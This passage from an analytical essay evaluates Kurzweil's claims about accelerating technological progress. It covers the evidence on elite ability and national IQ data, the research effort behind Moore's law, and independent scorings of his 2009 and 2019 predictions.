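- In mid-nineteenth-century census data for almost 90 French departments, those with more subscribers had higher disposable incomes, industrial wages and industrial output.
- In a survey of more than 14,000 firms from 1839 to 1847, firms in areas with more subscribers were more productive if they belonged to innovative industries, which the authors identified from British patents. Firms in older industries were not.

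Wealth could also explain the link between subscribers and growth, because subscribers needed money and rich people can pay for factories. Squicciarini and Voigtländer used the presence of noble families as a proxy for wealth and found that it predicted growth only where there were also many subscribers. Total book sales per head did not predict growth, but sales of the *Descriptions des Arts et Métiers*, a collection of French manufacturing knowledge, were strongly associated with it. The link between subscribers and growth held both before and after the French Revolution, which makes political institutions a less likely cause. Squicciarini and Voigtländer do not think the *Encyclopédie* itself created these elites, since towns that had scientific societies before 1750 tended to have more subscribers later. They also allow that culture or geography may have produced both the elites and some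 of the growth.

This is better evidence against Kurzweil than La Griffe's, because it compares towns within one country. Manufacturers in any French town could in principle adopt the same British machinery, so differences in available technology cannot easily explain why some towns did so much more with it than others. The difference came from the people who could understand the machinery. However, these elites had much less effect on growth before there was modern technology to adopt. The results fit a process in which tools and people make each other more useful, and they concern the spread of inventions more than their creation.

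The subscriptions are not evidence for an ability threshold. Nobody tested the subscribers, and 7,000 subscriptions in a country of about 25 million people is roughly one for every 3,500 people, while one person in 44 has an IQ above 130. Birth, income and curiosity decided who subscribed, and intelligence may or may not have mattered much.

The French figures also cast doubt on the calculation about countries A and B. If literacy were independent of ability, a more literate town should have had more literate people of high ability, and so more growth. But literacy was unrelated to the number of subscribers and did not predict growth, probably because the people who adopted new techniques came from families who taught their children to read anyway. Wider literacy among labourers would then have added few such people.

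Literacy does not explain why industry began in Britain, either. Britain had about 10 million people in 1800, and roughly half could sign their names. It therefore had more literate people than Scandinavia, which fits the idea that the number of literate people drives progress. China is harder to reconcile with that idea, because even if only a tenth of its 300 million or more people could read, they outnumbered the literate British several times over. Ambitious Chinese students mostly prepared for examinations in classical texts, while a small but growing number of British engineers and craftsmen read about mechanics. Progress must also depend on what literate people choose to study and whether anyone rewards them for applying it.

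### Top scorers and average pupils

Researchers can measure the ablest pupils in modern countries directly, which La Griffe could not do. Rindermann, Sailer and Thompson used international school tests from 1995 to 2007 for 90 countries. They took each country's score at the 95th percentile, which only the best 5 percent of pupils exceed, rather than calculating the top of the distribution from the average. They compared this score, the average and the 5th percentile with national income, patents, Nobel Prizes and numbers of scientists. The 95th-percentile score was generally the most closely associated with good outcomes.

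Rindermann and Thompson (2011), in *Cognitive Capitalism*, developed this into an explanation of wealth. In their model, an able intellectual class makes a country richer by advancing science and technology and improving economic and political institutions. Each additional IQ point in the national average was associated with $229 more income per person, and each additional point among the top 5 percent with $468 more. One of their measures of achievement was the political scientist Charles Murray's list of eminent people through history. Murray ranked people by how much space reference works give them, so his list has some of the same weaknesses as Kurzweil's milestones.

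The difference between $229 and $468 is much weaker evidence for the smart fraction than it seems. Rindermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the average score and the 95th percentile, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. Countries with able elites almost always have high averages too, so very few cases can help separate the effects of the two. With this much overlap, the margin of error on each effect is about four times as wide as it would be if the two were unrelated.

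Another problem is that the 2009 study uses income figures from 1998 and 2003, when most of the pupils tested had not yet started work. Their scores are only a proxy for those of their parents' generation. Rich countries can also afford better schools, so some of the correlation must come from wealth raising test scores.

The measure that Rindermann and colleagues used also does not match the theory. A smart fraction is the share of people above a fixed level, and that share can differ greatly between countries. Rindermann and colleagues instead measured how well the top 5 percent of pupils did in each country. In the average country, the 95th percentile was equivalent to an IQ of 111, on a scale where Britain averages 100, so in many countries most of this elite would fall short of 130.

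The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann did use fixed levels. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), they compared mathematics and science scores with economic growth from 1960 to 2000 in 50 countries. The tests have an average of 500 in rich countries and a standard deviation of 100. They measured the share of pupils who reached 400 points, which they regarded as basic literacy in those subjects, and the share who reached 600.

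| Change in a country's pupils | Associated rise in annual growth |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points more reach 400 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 10 percentage points more reach 600 | 1.3 percentage points |
| 2.5 percentage points more reach 600 | about 0.3 percentage points |

The first two rows suggest that a percentage point more top scorers matters about four times as much as a percentage point more pupils with basic skills. But countries differ far less in their share of top scorers, so adding 10 points there would be a very large change. An increase of 10 points in the share with basic skills and an increase of 2.5 points in the share of top scorers are each about half of the usual difference between countries, and they have almost the same effect on growth. Hanushek and Woessmann also found that top scorers contributed more in countries where more pupils had basic skills, presumably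 because engineers can achieve more with technicians who can read a manual.

This evidence suggests that the few and the many both matter, which counts against the smart-fraction argument, in which people below the threshold contribute nothing to progress. Supporters could answer that a poor country grows mainly by adopting existing technology, and that ordinary workers matter more for this than for invention. That is a fair answer, but it also makes growth in 50 countries weak evidence about what drives discovery. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye, two education researchers, later found that the test scores had a much weaker relationship with growth after 1995, so even the result for economic growth may not be stable.

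### The quality of national IQ data

School tests cover too few countries and years for many purposes, so researchers often use Lynn's national IQs instead. Lynn and his co-authors have revised these figures several times since 2002. Their first book gave measured averages for 81 countries and estimates for another 104, based mostly on the scores of neighbouring countries.

Some of the measurements were worse than the estimates. A comment on *Jelte Wicherts lays down the stats on IQ*, a 2010 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes a paper that excluded Equatorial Guinea from Lynn and Vanhanen's 2006 data. The country's figure came from children with intellectual disabilities in Spain.

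The European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association, a scholarly society, rejected the whole dataset in 2020. In a statement in its *Code of Conduct*, it objected that many samples were too small or unrepresentative, that some consisted entirely of children, and that others came from people who did not live in the country. It added that Lynn appeared in some cases to have chosen the lowest-scoring of several available samples, which made the results artificially low for certain countries, particularly those with a Black majority. The association's committee concluded that "no reliable evolutionary work should be using these data", and said that the problems remained in the latest version. In the same year, Cory Clark and colleagues retracted a paper in *Psychological Science* because they no longer trusted the national IQs in it.

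Errors of this kind matter more in smart-fraction theory than in most other uses of the data. If a country's true average is 105 but a poor sample puts it at 100, the share of people above 130 will appear to be 2.3 percent instead of 4.8 percent, and the true share above 145 will be almost three times the estimate. A theory about the far end of a distribution therefore needs much better data than a theory about averages, but the data used for smart-fraction theory have been worse.

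Rindermann and colleagues partly answer this by comparing national IQs with school tests, which use larger and more carefully chosen samples. The correlation is 0.87 across the 86 countries that have both, which could hardly be so high if Lynn's figures were meaningless. But the two sources could rank countries similarly even with large errors for particular countries. The school tests also omit children who are not in school, and fewer of the poorest countries take part.

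EHBEA also objects that the tests do not measure the same thing everywhere, a problem that better sampling would not solve. Studies of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, and of children in Mali found that people with low IQ scores did not do correspondingly badly on familiar tasks. Even tests without words may favour people who learned to analyse flat drawings at school. A low national score may therefore reflect how little schooling people have had, and nobody disputes that people without schooling are at a disadvantage in research.

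The Flynn effect, a rise in average scores of about 3 points per decade in industrial countries for much of the twentieth century, is another reason for doubt. At that rate, scores would rise 30 points in a century, and half the population would exceed a score that only 2.3 percent had reached at the start. If scores measured the ability to make discoveries, the smart fraction would have grown more than twentyfold. Discoveries per person showed no such growth, and by Huebner's count they fell.

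The gains may well reflect familiarity with tests and abstract reasoning more than underlying ability, as a supporter can reply, but the same could then be true of differences between countries. Wicherts, Borsboom and Dolan (2010), in *Why national IQs do not support evolutionary theories of intelligence*, object that evolutionary explanations of these differences depend on the Flynn effect being absent or the same everywhere. Scores have had less time to rise in countries that began industrialising later, so their present scores partly reflect their stage of development, and wealth would explain the scores at least as well as the reverse.

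### Able people who never become inventors

Ability leads to discovery less often than the argument suggests, even within a rich country. The economists Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and three colleagues linked 1.2 million American inventors to tax records in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). Children of parents in the top 1 percent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes.

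The researchers also had mathematics scores from about age eight for pupils in New York City. Differences in these scores accounted for less than a third of the gap in invention between children from richer and poorer families. High scorers were more likely to become inventors, but mainly if they came from well-off families. The remaining gap could reflect abilities that the tests missed or that developed later.

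Children who grew up in areas with many inventors were also more likely to become inventors, and in the same narrow fields. For instance, a child from an area that specialised in medical devices was more likely to patent a medical device. General ability would not explain why they invented in those particular fields, but knowing adults who worked in them might. Bell and his colleagues calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families.

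Von Neumann had similarly thought that social pressures produced the scientists of Budapest. The right schools and ambitions could appear in one city and disappear within a few decades, which an able population could hardly do.

Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule asked the same question across countries in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020). They followed people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications and 4.5 percent more citations in later life. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries later published 34 percent less than those from high-income countries and received 56 percent fewer citations.

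This study gives some support to people who stress exceptional talent, and it counts against the idea of a threshold. Almost all Olympiad contestants must be far above 130, yet small differences between them at the age of 17 or 18 still predicted how much mathematics they would produce. The results for poorer countries show that talent can go to waste even after a national team has identified and trained it. Millions of children who never enter such a competition probably face greater obstacles.

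Mathematicians need little equipment, so differences in tools are unlikely to explain much of that gap. Some contestants from poorer countries took jobs outside mathematics, which may have been a better use of their abilities from their own point of view but left fewer people working on the problems.

### Trained people and national averages

Good evidence suggests that progress requires large numbers of trained people. It comes from the French towns, Kremer's isolated regions and the inventors in American tax records, and none of it depends on comparing the intelligence of nations. A second claim, often made alongside the first in this literature, is that national test scores explain which countries advance, or how fast. This claim lacks good evidence, because it depends on poor data for much of the world and on a causal assumption that the data cannot confirm. In one of their own tests,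 Hanushek and Woessmann found that average scores in the country of origin predicted the earnings of immigrants to the United States who had gone to school in that country, but not of immigrants from the same country who had gone to American schools. At least for earnings, then, the scores seem to reflect what schools taught more than any fixed quality of a population.

Kurzweil's critics can rely on the claim about trained people alone, because growth in the number of capable researchers would be a rival explanation of his curve whether or not their scores had changed.

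About 12 percent of adults were literate in 1820 and about 87 percent are today, while world population has grown from a little over 1 billion to more than 8 billion. Together these changes imply that the literate population has grown roughly fiftyfold, or about 2 percent a year for two centuries. Universal literacy would now increase it by only another 15 percent, so most of the growth available from raising literacy rates has already happened. Higher education and better opportunities for people who can already read could contribute much more.

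Even this increase is too slow to explain the progress of computers by itself. If the number of chip researchers had grown only as fast as the literate population, Jones's equation, with his estimate for chips, would give sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, or a doubling every seven years. On Kurzweil's curve, computing power per dollar was doubling every 14 months in 2000. If people account for that pace, the number of chip researchers must have grown much faster than the literate population.

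## Who kept the computing curve going

Economists have estimated how much research went into chips, and their figures can be used to test Kurzweil's account on the technology that suits it best. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers the steadiest part of his computing curve. If better tools alone could keep any technology improving exponentially, they should do so for chips, because engineers design each generation of chips on computers built with the previous one.

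### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratories at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote an article about the future of chips for the magazine *Electronics*. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) reconstructs his argument. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it had, so adding components made each one cheaper. But crowded chips failed more often in manufacture, so the cost per component was lowest at an intermediate number, about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore judged that this number had doubled every year since 1959, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He thought this required no new science and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed."

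In 1975, by then at Intel, Moore worked out where the growth had come from. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and smaller components had raised density 32-fold, together giving a factor of 640. He attributed a further factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as layouts that wasted less space. Tuomi objects that this assumes a chip with 64,000 components, when Moore's own chart showed about 32,000. With the lower count, cleverness would still account for a factor of 50, more than either larger chips or smaller components. Moore thought engineers had nearly exhausted such improvements, and lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years. People soon began calling this version Moore's law.

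### Density and price-performance

Other writers kept changing which quantity was supposed to double. Tuomi finds that in the 1980s they usually meant the number of transistors on a chip, doubling every 18 months, and in the 1990s processor power, then the computing power that a fixed sum would buy. Kurzweil's chart shows this last quantity, called price-performance. Density can double without improving price-performance, for example when a chip has twice as many transistors but costs twice as much and runs no more than twice as fast.

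People confuse the two because they rose together for decades. Smaller transistors also switched faster, and in his talk for Edge, Kurzweil reasoned that doubling both the number of transistors and their speed every two years quadruples a chip's power, which amounts to doubling it every year. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus found that computer power grew 18 percent a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law would imply. The gain from speed largely ended in the mid-2000s, when overheating stopped engineers from raising clock speeds much further.

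### Eighteen times the research

The main study of the effort behind Moore's law is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones (whose equation for ideas appeared earlier), John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It concludes that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of chip researchers from research spending rather than a direct count. It adds up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's budget went on chips. It then divides the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result, called the effective number of researchers, is the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

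Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by the effective number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues assume a constant growth rate from 1971 to 2014 of about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, which is a doubling every two years. Since the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over those 43 years, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or about 6.8 percent a year. The table smooths the growth in researchers into a steady rise.

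| Year | Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | Annual growth in density | Growth per 1971-sized research force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 1981 | 2.0 | 35% | 18% |
| 1991 | 3.8 | 35% | 9% |
| 2001 | 7.5 | 35% | 4.7% |
| 2014 | 18 | 35% | 1.9% |

We can also use these figures to test Kurzweil's fuller model, in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N, the resources devoted to computation. If we take N to be research spending, this is the same assumption of constant research productivity that Bloom and colleagues tested. An 18-fold rise in N should have made chips improve 18 times as fast, with density doubling about every six weeks by 2014, but it was still doubling about every two years.

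Kurzweil could fairly object that he tracks price-performance, which did speed up. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a computation fell by 22 percent a year in the 1970s and by 64 percent a year after 1980. On the smoothed figures, research effort rose about eightfold between 1975 and 2006, when Nordhaus's data end. If the rate of improvement roughly tripled over the same years, research productivity fell by a factor of less than three. However, improvement was slower in the 1970s than in any other decade since the war, and starting from the average for 1945 to 1980 makes the fall nearly fivefold. So the 18-fold figure exaggerates the decline in research productivity when progress is measured by price-performance, but productivity still fell.

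### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity almost everywhere they looked. It fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments that reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. Among publicly traded American companies, it fell in more than 85 percent of cases, by an average of around 10 percent a year.

Chips, the fastest-improving technology of the age, did worse than crops by this measure because they went through 21 doublings in the period, whereas a crop yield may take decades to double once. Jones's estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find allow a fairer comparison. From them we can work out how many researchers a field needs to keep improving at the same percentage rate after its technology has doubled.

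| Field | Annual fall in research productivity | Researchers needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 1.15 times as many |
| American economy | 5.1% | 8 times as many |
| Corn and soybeans | about 5% | 64 to 128 times as many |

Chips come much closer than the other technologies to improving without extra people. This supports Kurzweil's argument about computing but weakens his claim to have found a general law, because his main example is a technology in which the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown unusually slowly.

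Research productivity across the whole economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, which bears on Kurzweil's argument that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit. Bloom and colleagues consider the same possibility. If people kept opening new fields fast enough to make up for diminishing returns on steam engines, then electric power, then semiconductors, research productivity should be stable for all fields combined. But effective research rose 23-fold, while productivity growth, the output of that research, fell by a little less than half. There was a slight recovery in the 1990s, when computers were spreading through American business, but it did not last.

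### Objections to the measure

The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions of chip research, and the fall ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold across the industry. Counting only Intel's research gives a fall of about 350-fold, but that mostly reflects the growth of one firm, since Intel was new in 1971 and had only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. Leaving out early research would make the rise in research look too steep, so they included firms that are no longer prominent, such as Fairchild. The lower estimates also try to exclude some of the research that went into making chips use less power or into chips for cars and televisions.

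If researchers duplicated each other's work so much that useful effort grew only with the square root of their number, it would have grown 4.2-fold instead of 18-fold. Research productivity would still have fallen by three quarters.

A more basic objection is that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, and they admit that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Counting the transistors added to a chip each year would instead suggest that research had become more productive, because that number grew by a factor of millions while research effort rose 18-fold. Which measure is better is debatable for most purposes, but percentage growth is the right one for testing Kurzweil because he claims that growth is exponential or faster.

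The headline number of researchers is calculated by dividing total research spending by a wage, but that spending also covers computers, design software and laboratory equipment. The study therefore shows that Moore's law required far more resources, but not that it required exactly 18 times as many engineers. Still, a research budget cannot grow that much over four decades without employing many more engineers.

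### The roadmap and the prophecy

The regularity of Moore's law needs a separate explanation, since more research does not by itself produce a doubling every two years. The doubling was regular partly because companies planned for it. From 1992 the American semiconductor industry published a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade when Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined. It set out, up to 15 years ahead, how small chip features should be by a given year and what every step of manufacturing would have to achieve to get there. Colours in its tables marked the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet.

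This mattered because no firm could produce a new generation of chips alone. A company that makes machines for printing circuits has little reason to develop one that prints finer circuits unless the suppliers of masks, chemicals and measuring instruments will be ready at the same time. The roadmap gave them all the same date to work towards. Its organisers published the last edition in 2016, when few manufacturers could still afford to make the most advanced chips and their plans had diverged.

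Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, had already argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that Moore's law was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, sustained by engineers' and investors' belief that it would continue. A firm that expects its rivals to double density in two years has to fund enough research to do the same, and when all firms reason this way, the doubling happens. Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, held a similar view. Kurzweil quoted him in 2001 as calling the trend "a set of industry expectations and goals", but thought something deeper was going on.

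Tuomi rejects the prophecy for a different reason: the industry did not follow the law. When Moore plotted Intel's chips of 1977 and 1978 in a later article, most had between a tenth and a thousandth of the number of components on his curve. Tuomi thinks that unusual economic conditions drove the industry instead. Demand seemed unlimited, so firms could sell whatever they learned to make, and with the microprocessor they passed much of the cost of designing complex systems on to the people who wrote software for it.

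His evidence counts against a strict version of MacKenzie's claim but not the moderate one, because firms can organise their research around a target even if many of their products miss it. In the late 1990s manufacturers released new generations every two years instead of the three set out in the roadmap, apparently because each wanted to be ahead of competitors who had read the same document. Belief in the schedule could bring in money and engineers, but it could not solve manufacturing problems. Intel intended to sell chips from its 10-nanometre process in 2016 but did not make them in large numbers until 2019.

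### A trend older than Moore

Kurzweil's first reply to such explanations is that the trend began long before Moore noticed it. His chart of 49 machines starts with the calculators used in the 1890 census, decades before anyone could have aimed at Moore's law or followed a roadmap. Tuomi argued in *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003) that the history of computing did not support the accelerating growth Kurzweil saw in it.

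Nordhaus's work is a good independent check because he measured how fast 253 devices, from adding machines to modern computers, performed standard tasks. The table gives his growth rates as doubling times, next to Kurzweil's.

| Nordhaus's period | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1940s | about 23 years | 3 years (1910–1950) |
| 1945–1980 | 1.9 years | 2 years (1950–1966) |
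| 1980–2006 | 1.1 years | 1 year (by 2001) |

Kurzweil and Nordhaus agree closely about the period after the war, including on the acceleration, so Tuomi's doubts go too far for that period. They disagree about the decades before it. Nordhaus finds improvement of only about 3 percent a year, probably no better than the economy as a whole, followed by a sharp break in about 1944. At 3 percent, price-performance would roughly triple between 1900 and 1940, whereas Kurzweil's formula gives a rise of about 6,000-fold. Nordhaus warns of large errors in his early figures, with estimates for the same machine differing by as much as a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference. The appearance of steady acceleration seems to come from drawing a smooth curve through half a century of slow progress and a sudden jump.

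Kurzweil is therefore right that rapid progress came before Moore's law, but by about twenty years, not seventy. This shows that neither Moore's forecast nor the roadmap started that progress, but not that tools did. Adding machines had been on sale for decades without making later ones much better. Rapid progress began when governments at war paid mathematicians and engineers to build electronic computers, which they designed without the help of computers. Electronics made this advance possible, but the feedback Kurzweil describes could hardly have begun until the machines existed.

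### Chips that help to design chips

His second reply is stronger. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew its layout by hand in 1970. Nobody could do that for a chip with billions, so software now selects the components, places them, routes the wires and simulates the result before manufacture. That software runs on earlier chips, and later chips could not exist without it, so the feedback that Kurzweil described in Edge's 2004 collection is real.

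But the 18-fold rise in research happened while this software was improving, so the figures, like Jones's estimates, already include the benefit of better tools. Without the software, the industry would have needed even more people. In the late 1990s the roadmap's contributors estimated that the number of transistors a designer could handle was growing by about 21 percent a year, while the number on a chip was growing by 58 percent. Firms made up the difference by using larger teams and reusing old designs.

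Jones's equation gives a rough idea of how much of the rise in density came from past discoveries and how much from additional researchers. The table shows how much density would have risen if the research force had stayed at its 1971 size until 2014. It uses different values of φ, which measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones.

| Assumption | Rise in density, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
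| Existing ideas give no help (φ = 0) | 16-fold |
| Jones's estimate for chips (φ = 0.8) | about 1,000-fold |
| Kurzweil's model (φ = 1) | about 3 million-fold |

Density actually rose about 3 million-fold, with 18 times the research. On Jones's estimate, a constant research force would still have raised it about 1,000-fold, far more than if earlier discoveries had not helped. That is about 3,000 times less than Moore's law delivered, and by 2014 density would have been growing at about 9 percent a year instead of 35. If half the benefit of extra researchers, in percentage terms, was lost to duplication, the rise with a constant research force would have been nearer 10,000-fold. The calculation cannot separate design software from other useful knowledge, such as a better understanding of materials, so the software's share must be smaller than the table suggests.

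Kurzweil can still say that chip sales paid for the additional researchers. Better chips increased sales, and firms spent part of the income on research, which is close to what he means by an evolutionary process attracting resources as it becomes more effective. Tuomi, who does not side with Kurzweil, also describes the industry as driven largely from within. Reinvestment is probably the best explanation of how research could grow by almost 7 percent a year for so long. But the money was useful because there were engineers and physicists to hire, many of whom would otherwise have worked in other fields. A single industry can expand for decades by hiring people from other fields, but technology as a whole cannot hire from outside itself.

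If density kept doubling every two years until 2045, and research productivity kept falling at the same rate, the industry would need about eight times the research effort of 2014, or roughly 150 times that of 1971.

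## How his dated predictions fared by 2019, and where they stand now

Kurzweil also answers people who doubt his method by arguing that it has already worked. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, lists many predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 correct or nearly so. Independent assessors rated his predictions for that year much lower, and those for 2019 lower still.

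### His own marks for 2009

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He thought this fair because the book had dated its predictions by decade and his critics had been saying such things were decades or centuries away.

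His forecast for supercomputers is a good test of that tolerance. In the book, he predicted that a top machine would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second in 2009, but the fastest that year managed about 1.8 quadrillion. Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building a 20-quadrillion machine for 2012, and IBM delivered it. When speeds rise this fast, an 11-fold error in speed is only a three-year error in the date, so his defence is reasonable as long as speeds keep growing at that rate.

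His interpretations of his own predictions are harder to accept. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He had also predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included iPods worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. For the prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, he counted the printer on the desk and suggested that each core of a processor was a separate computer.

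The science journalist John Rennie objected to this kind of scoring in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil had told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. Read literally, the prediction was false. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it had already come true when he made it, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. Rennie also noted that Kurzweil complained of his critics' "myopic" readings while relying on exact wording himself. He defended his prediction of displays that project images into the eye by pointing out that he had never said they would be common.

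Rennie's criticism seems right, and it has held up since. One of the 12 "essentially correct" predictions was that computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings and pins to a thin book. Sixteen years later, companies sell smart rings, but the rings are mostly sensors that send readings to a phone.

### How the counting changes the score

Kurzweil's score also depends on how he divided the text into predictions. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book and claimed that 102 of them, or 94 percent, were correct or essentially correct. By October he counted 147 in the same text, and the figure had dropped to 86 percent.

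For an independent check, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. The volunteers came from LessWrong and a Reddit futurology forum, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, a LessWrong post about the exercise. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 judgements, 27 percent were "true", 15 percent "weakly true", 14 percent "weakly false" and 32 percent "false". The volunteers could not decide in the remaining 11 percent. Excluding the undecided cases, 48 percent of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true".

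One volunteer worked through the whole list and supplied almost a third of the judgements, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about a percentage point. The results differed more with a separate group of volunteers on Youtopia, a website that awarded points for good works. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that they rated 30 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong and his co-authors gave this result less weight because the assessment was neither blinded nor randomised.

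The software engineer Dan Luu scored Kurzweil more harshly in *futurist predictions*. Luu used a Wikipedia list, covering several books and target years, that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86 percent figure. Luu found 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7 out of 62 with looser criteria for inclusion.

| Scorer | Predictions scored | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
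| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 43% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | 59 for various years | 7% |

Much of the difference comes from how scorers treat predictions with several parts. Kurzweil wrote that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this false because only the book-sized computers existed, whereas someone who scored each size separately would have given partial credit. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, a scorer who counts the parts separately will mark 70 percent of them correct on average, while one who requires all three will mark the prediction correct only 34 percent of the time.

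Splitting can also give credit for very little. The 1999 book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the technology had not arrived. But splitting can also count against him, because if he predicts an invention and three things that depend on it, all four predictions are wrong when the invention does not appear.

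None of these percentages measures how hard the predictions were. Armstrong and his co-authors thought 42 percent was impressive because many of the predictions were specific. Luu found that the correct ones tended to be dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, and that the bold ones had failed. By the same strict method, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, so Kurzweil did about as well as other futurists. Luu's rule is fair for judging a claim of 86 percent accuracy, but it is too severe for judging whether someone had a useful picture of the future, because a forecast that gets two things right out of three still has some value.

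### The list for 2019

In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. He divided them into 105 statements and recruited 34 assessors, who made 3,078 judgements. Twenty-four of the assessors judged every statement.

| Judgement | 2009 list | 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
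| False | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil therefore did considerably worse over twenty years than over ten. The two columns are not quite comparable, because the volunteers who judged the predictions for 2009 had allowed him two extra years. Armstrong asked the later group to judge the world as it was in 2019 and to ignore the pandemic. Kurzweil had expected most teaching and meetings to happen remotely, and for part of 2020 many did. He had been right that the technology would be good enough, but until the pandemic most people preferred to meet in person.

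The scores for individual statements show which kinds of prediction failed. Assessors marked each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The standard deviation of the marks measures how much the assessors disagreed. It is 0 if they all give the same mark and 2 if half give 1 and half give 5.

| Prediction for 2019 | Assessors' marks |
|---|---|
| A human underclass remains an issue | average 1.3 |
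| People use near-unbreakable encryption, but privacy remains a major issue | average 1.4 |
| Students rarely lack access to a computer | standard deviation 1.7 |
| Electronic memory has fully replaced rotating disks | standard deviation 1.6 |
| Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes | all 5 |
| A projected image of a person can pass for someone physically present | all 5 |
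| A fully convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available | all 5 |
| People commonly use it for medical examinations and sex | all 5 |
| People often prefer it even when their partner is nearby | all 5 |

All five unanimous failures concern virtual reality. Kurzweil expected lenses or glasses that would place lifelike images in front of the user, and equipment that would reproduce touch over the whole body. By 2019 a good headset cost about $400, but people used headsets mostly for games and made video calls on flat screens. For touch, they had little more than vibrating controllers. Three of the five predictions depend on the missing touch technology and the other two on the missing displays, so two mistakes account for all five failures.

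The prediction about disks came closer. Phones and most new laptops stored their data on chips, as he expected, but manufacturers still shipped more than 300 million hard disks in 2019, many of them to data centres. The prediction that disks would be "fully replaced" was therefore false, although "mostly replaced in portable computers" would have been right. The assessors probably disagreed because some gave credit for the direction of change.

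Kurzweil was right about encryption. By 2019 more than a billion people were sending messages that even the company carrying them could not read, while phone companies and advertisers kept records of where the same people went. He had some help from the news, because the American government and software companies had been fighting over encryption since the early 1990s. His prediction about the underclass deserves less credit. Armstrong defended it by saying that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but few serious forecasters thought poverty would disappear in twenty years. The underclass prediction still counts as much in the totals as any other, because Armstrong had told the assessors to ignore how obvious a prediction was.

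Both groups of assessors volunteered through websites where people discuss AI and the future. They know more than most people about new technology, and many share Kurzweil's interests, but they may also enjoy proving a famous forecaster wrong. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result. The average standard deviation was 0.97, which means moderate disagreement. One reader of the results looked for patterns in the marks, but the strongest explained only 14 percent of the variation.

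The percentages are less precise than the number of judgements suggests, because they describe only 105 statements from one book, many of which are true or false together. The exact figure of 52 percent therefore means little. A different panel might have given Kurzweil somewhat better marks, but hardly enough to rate most of the predictions true.

### What $1,000 buys

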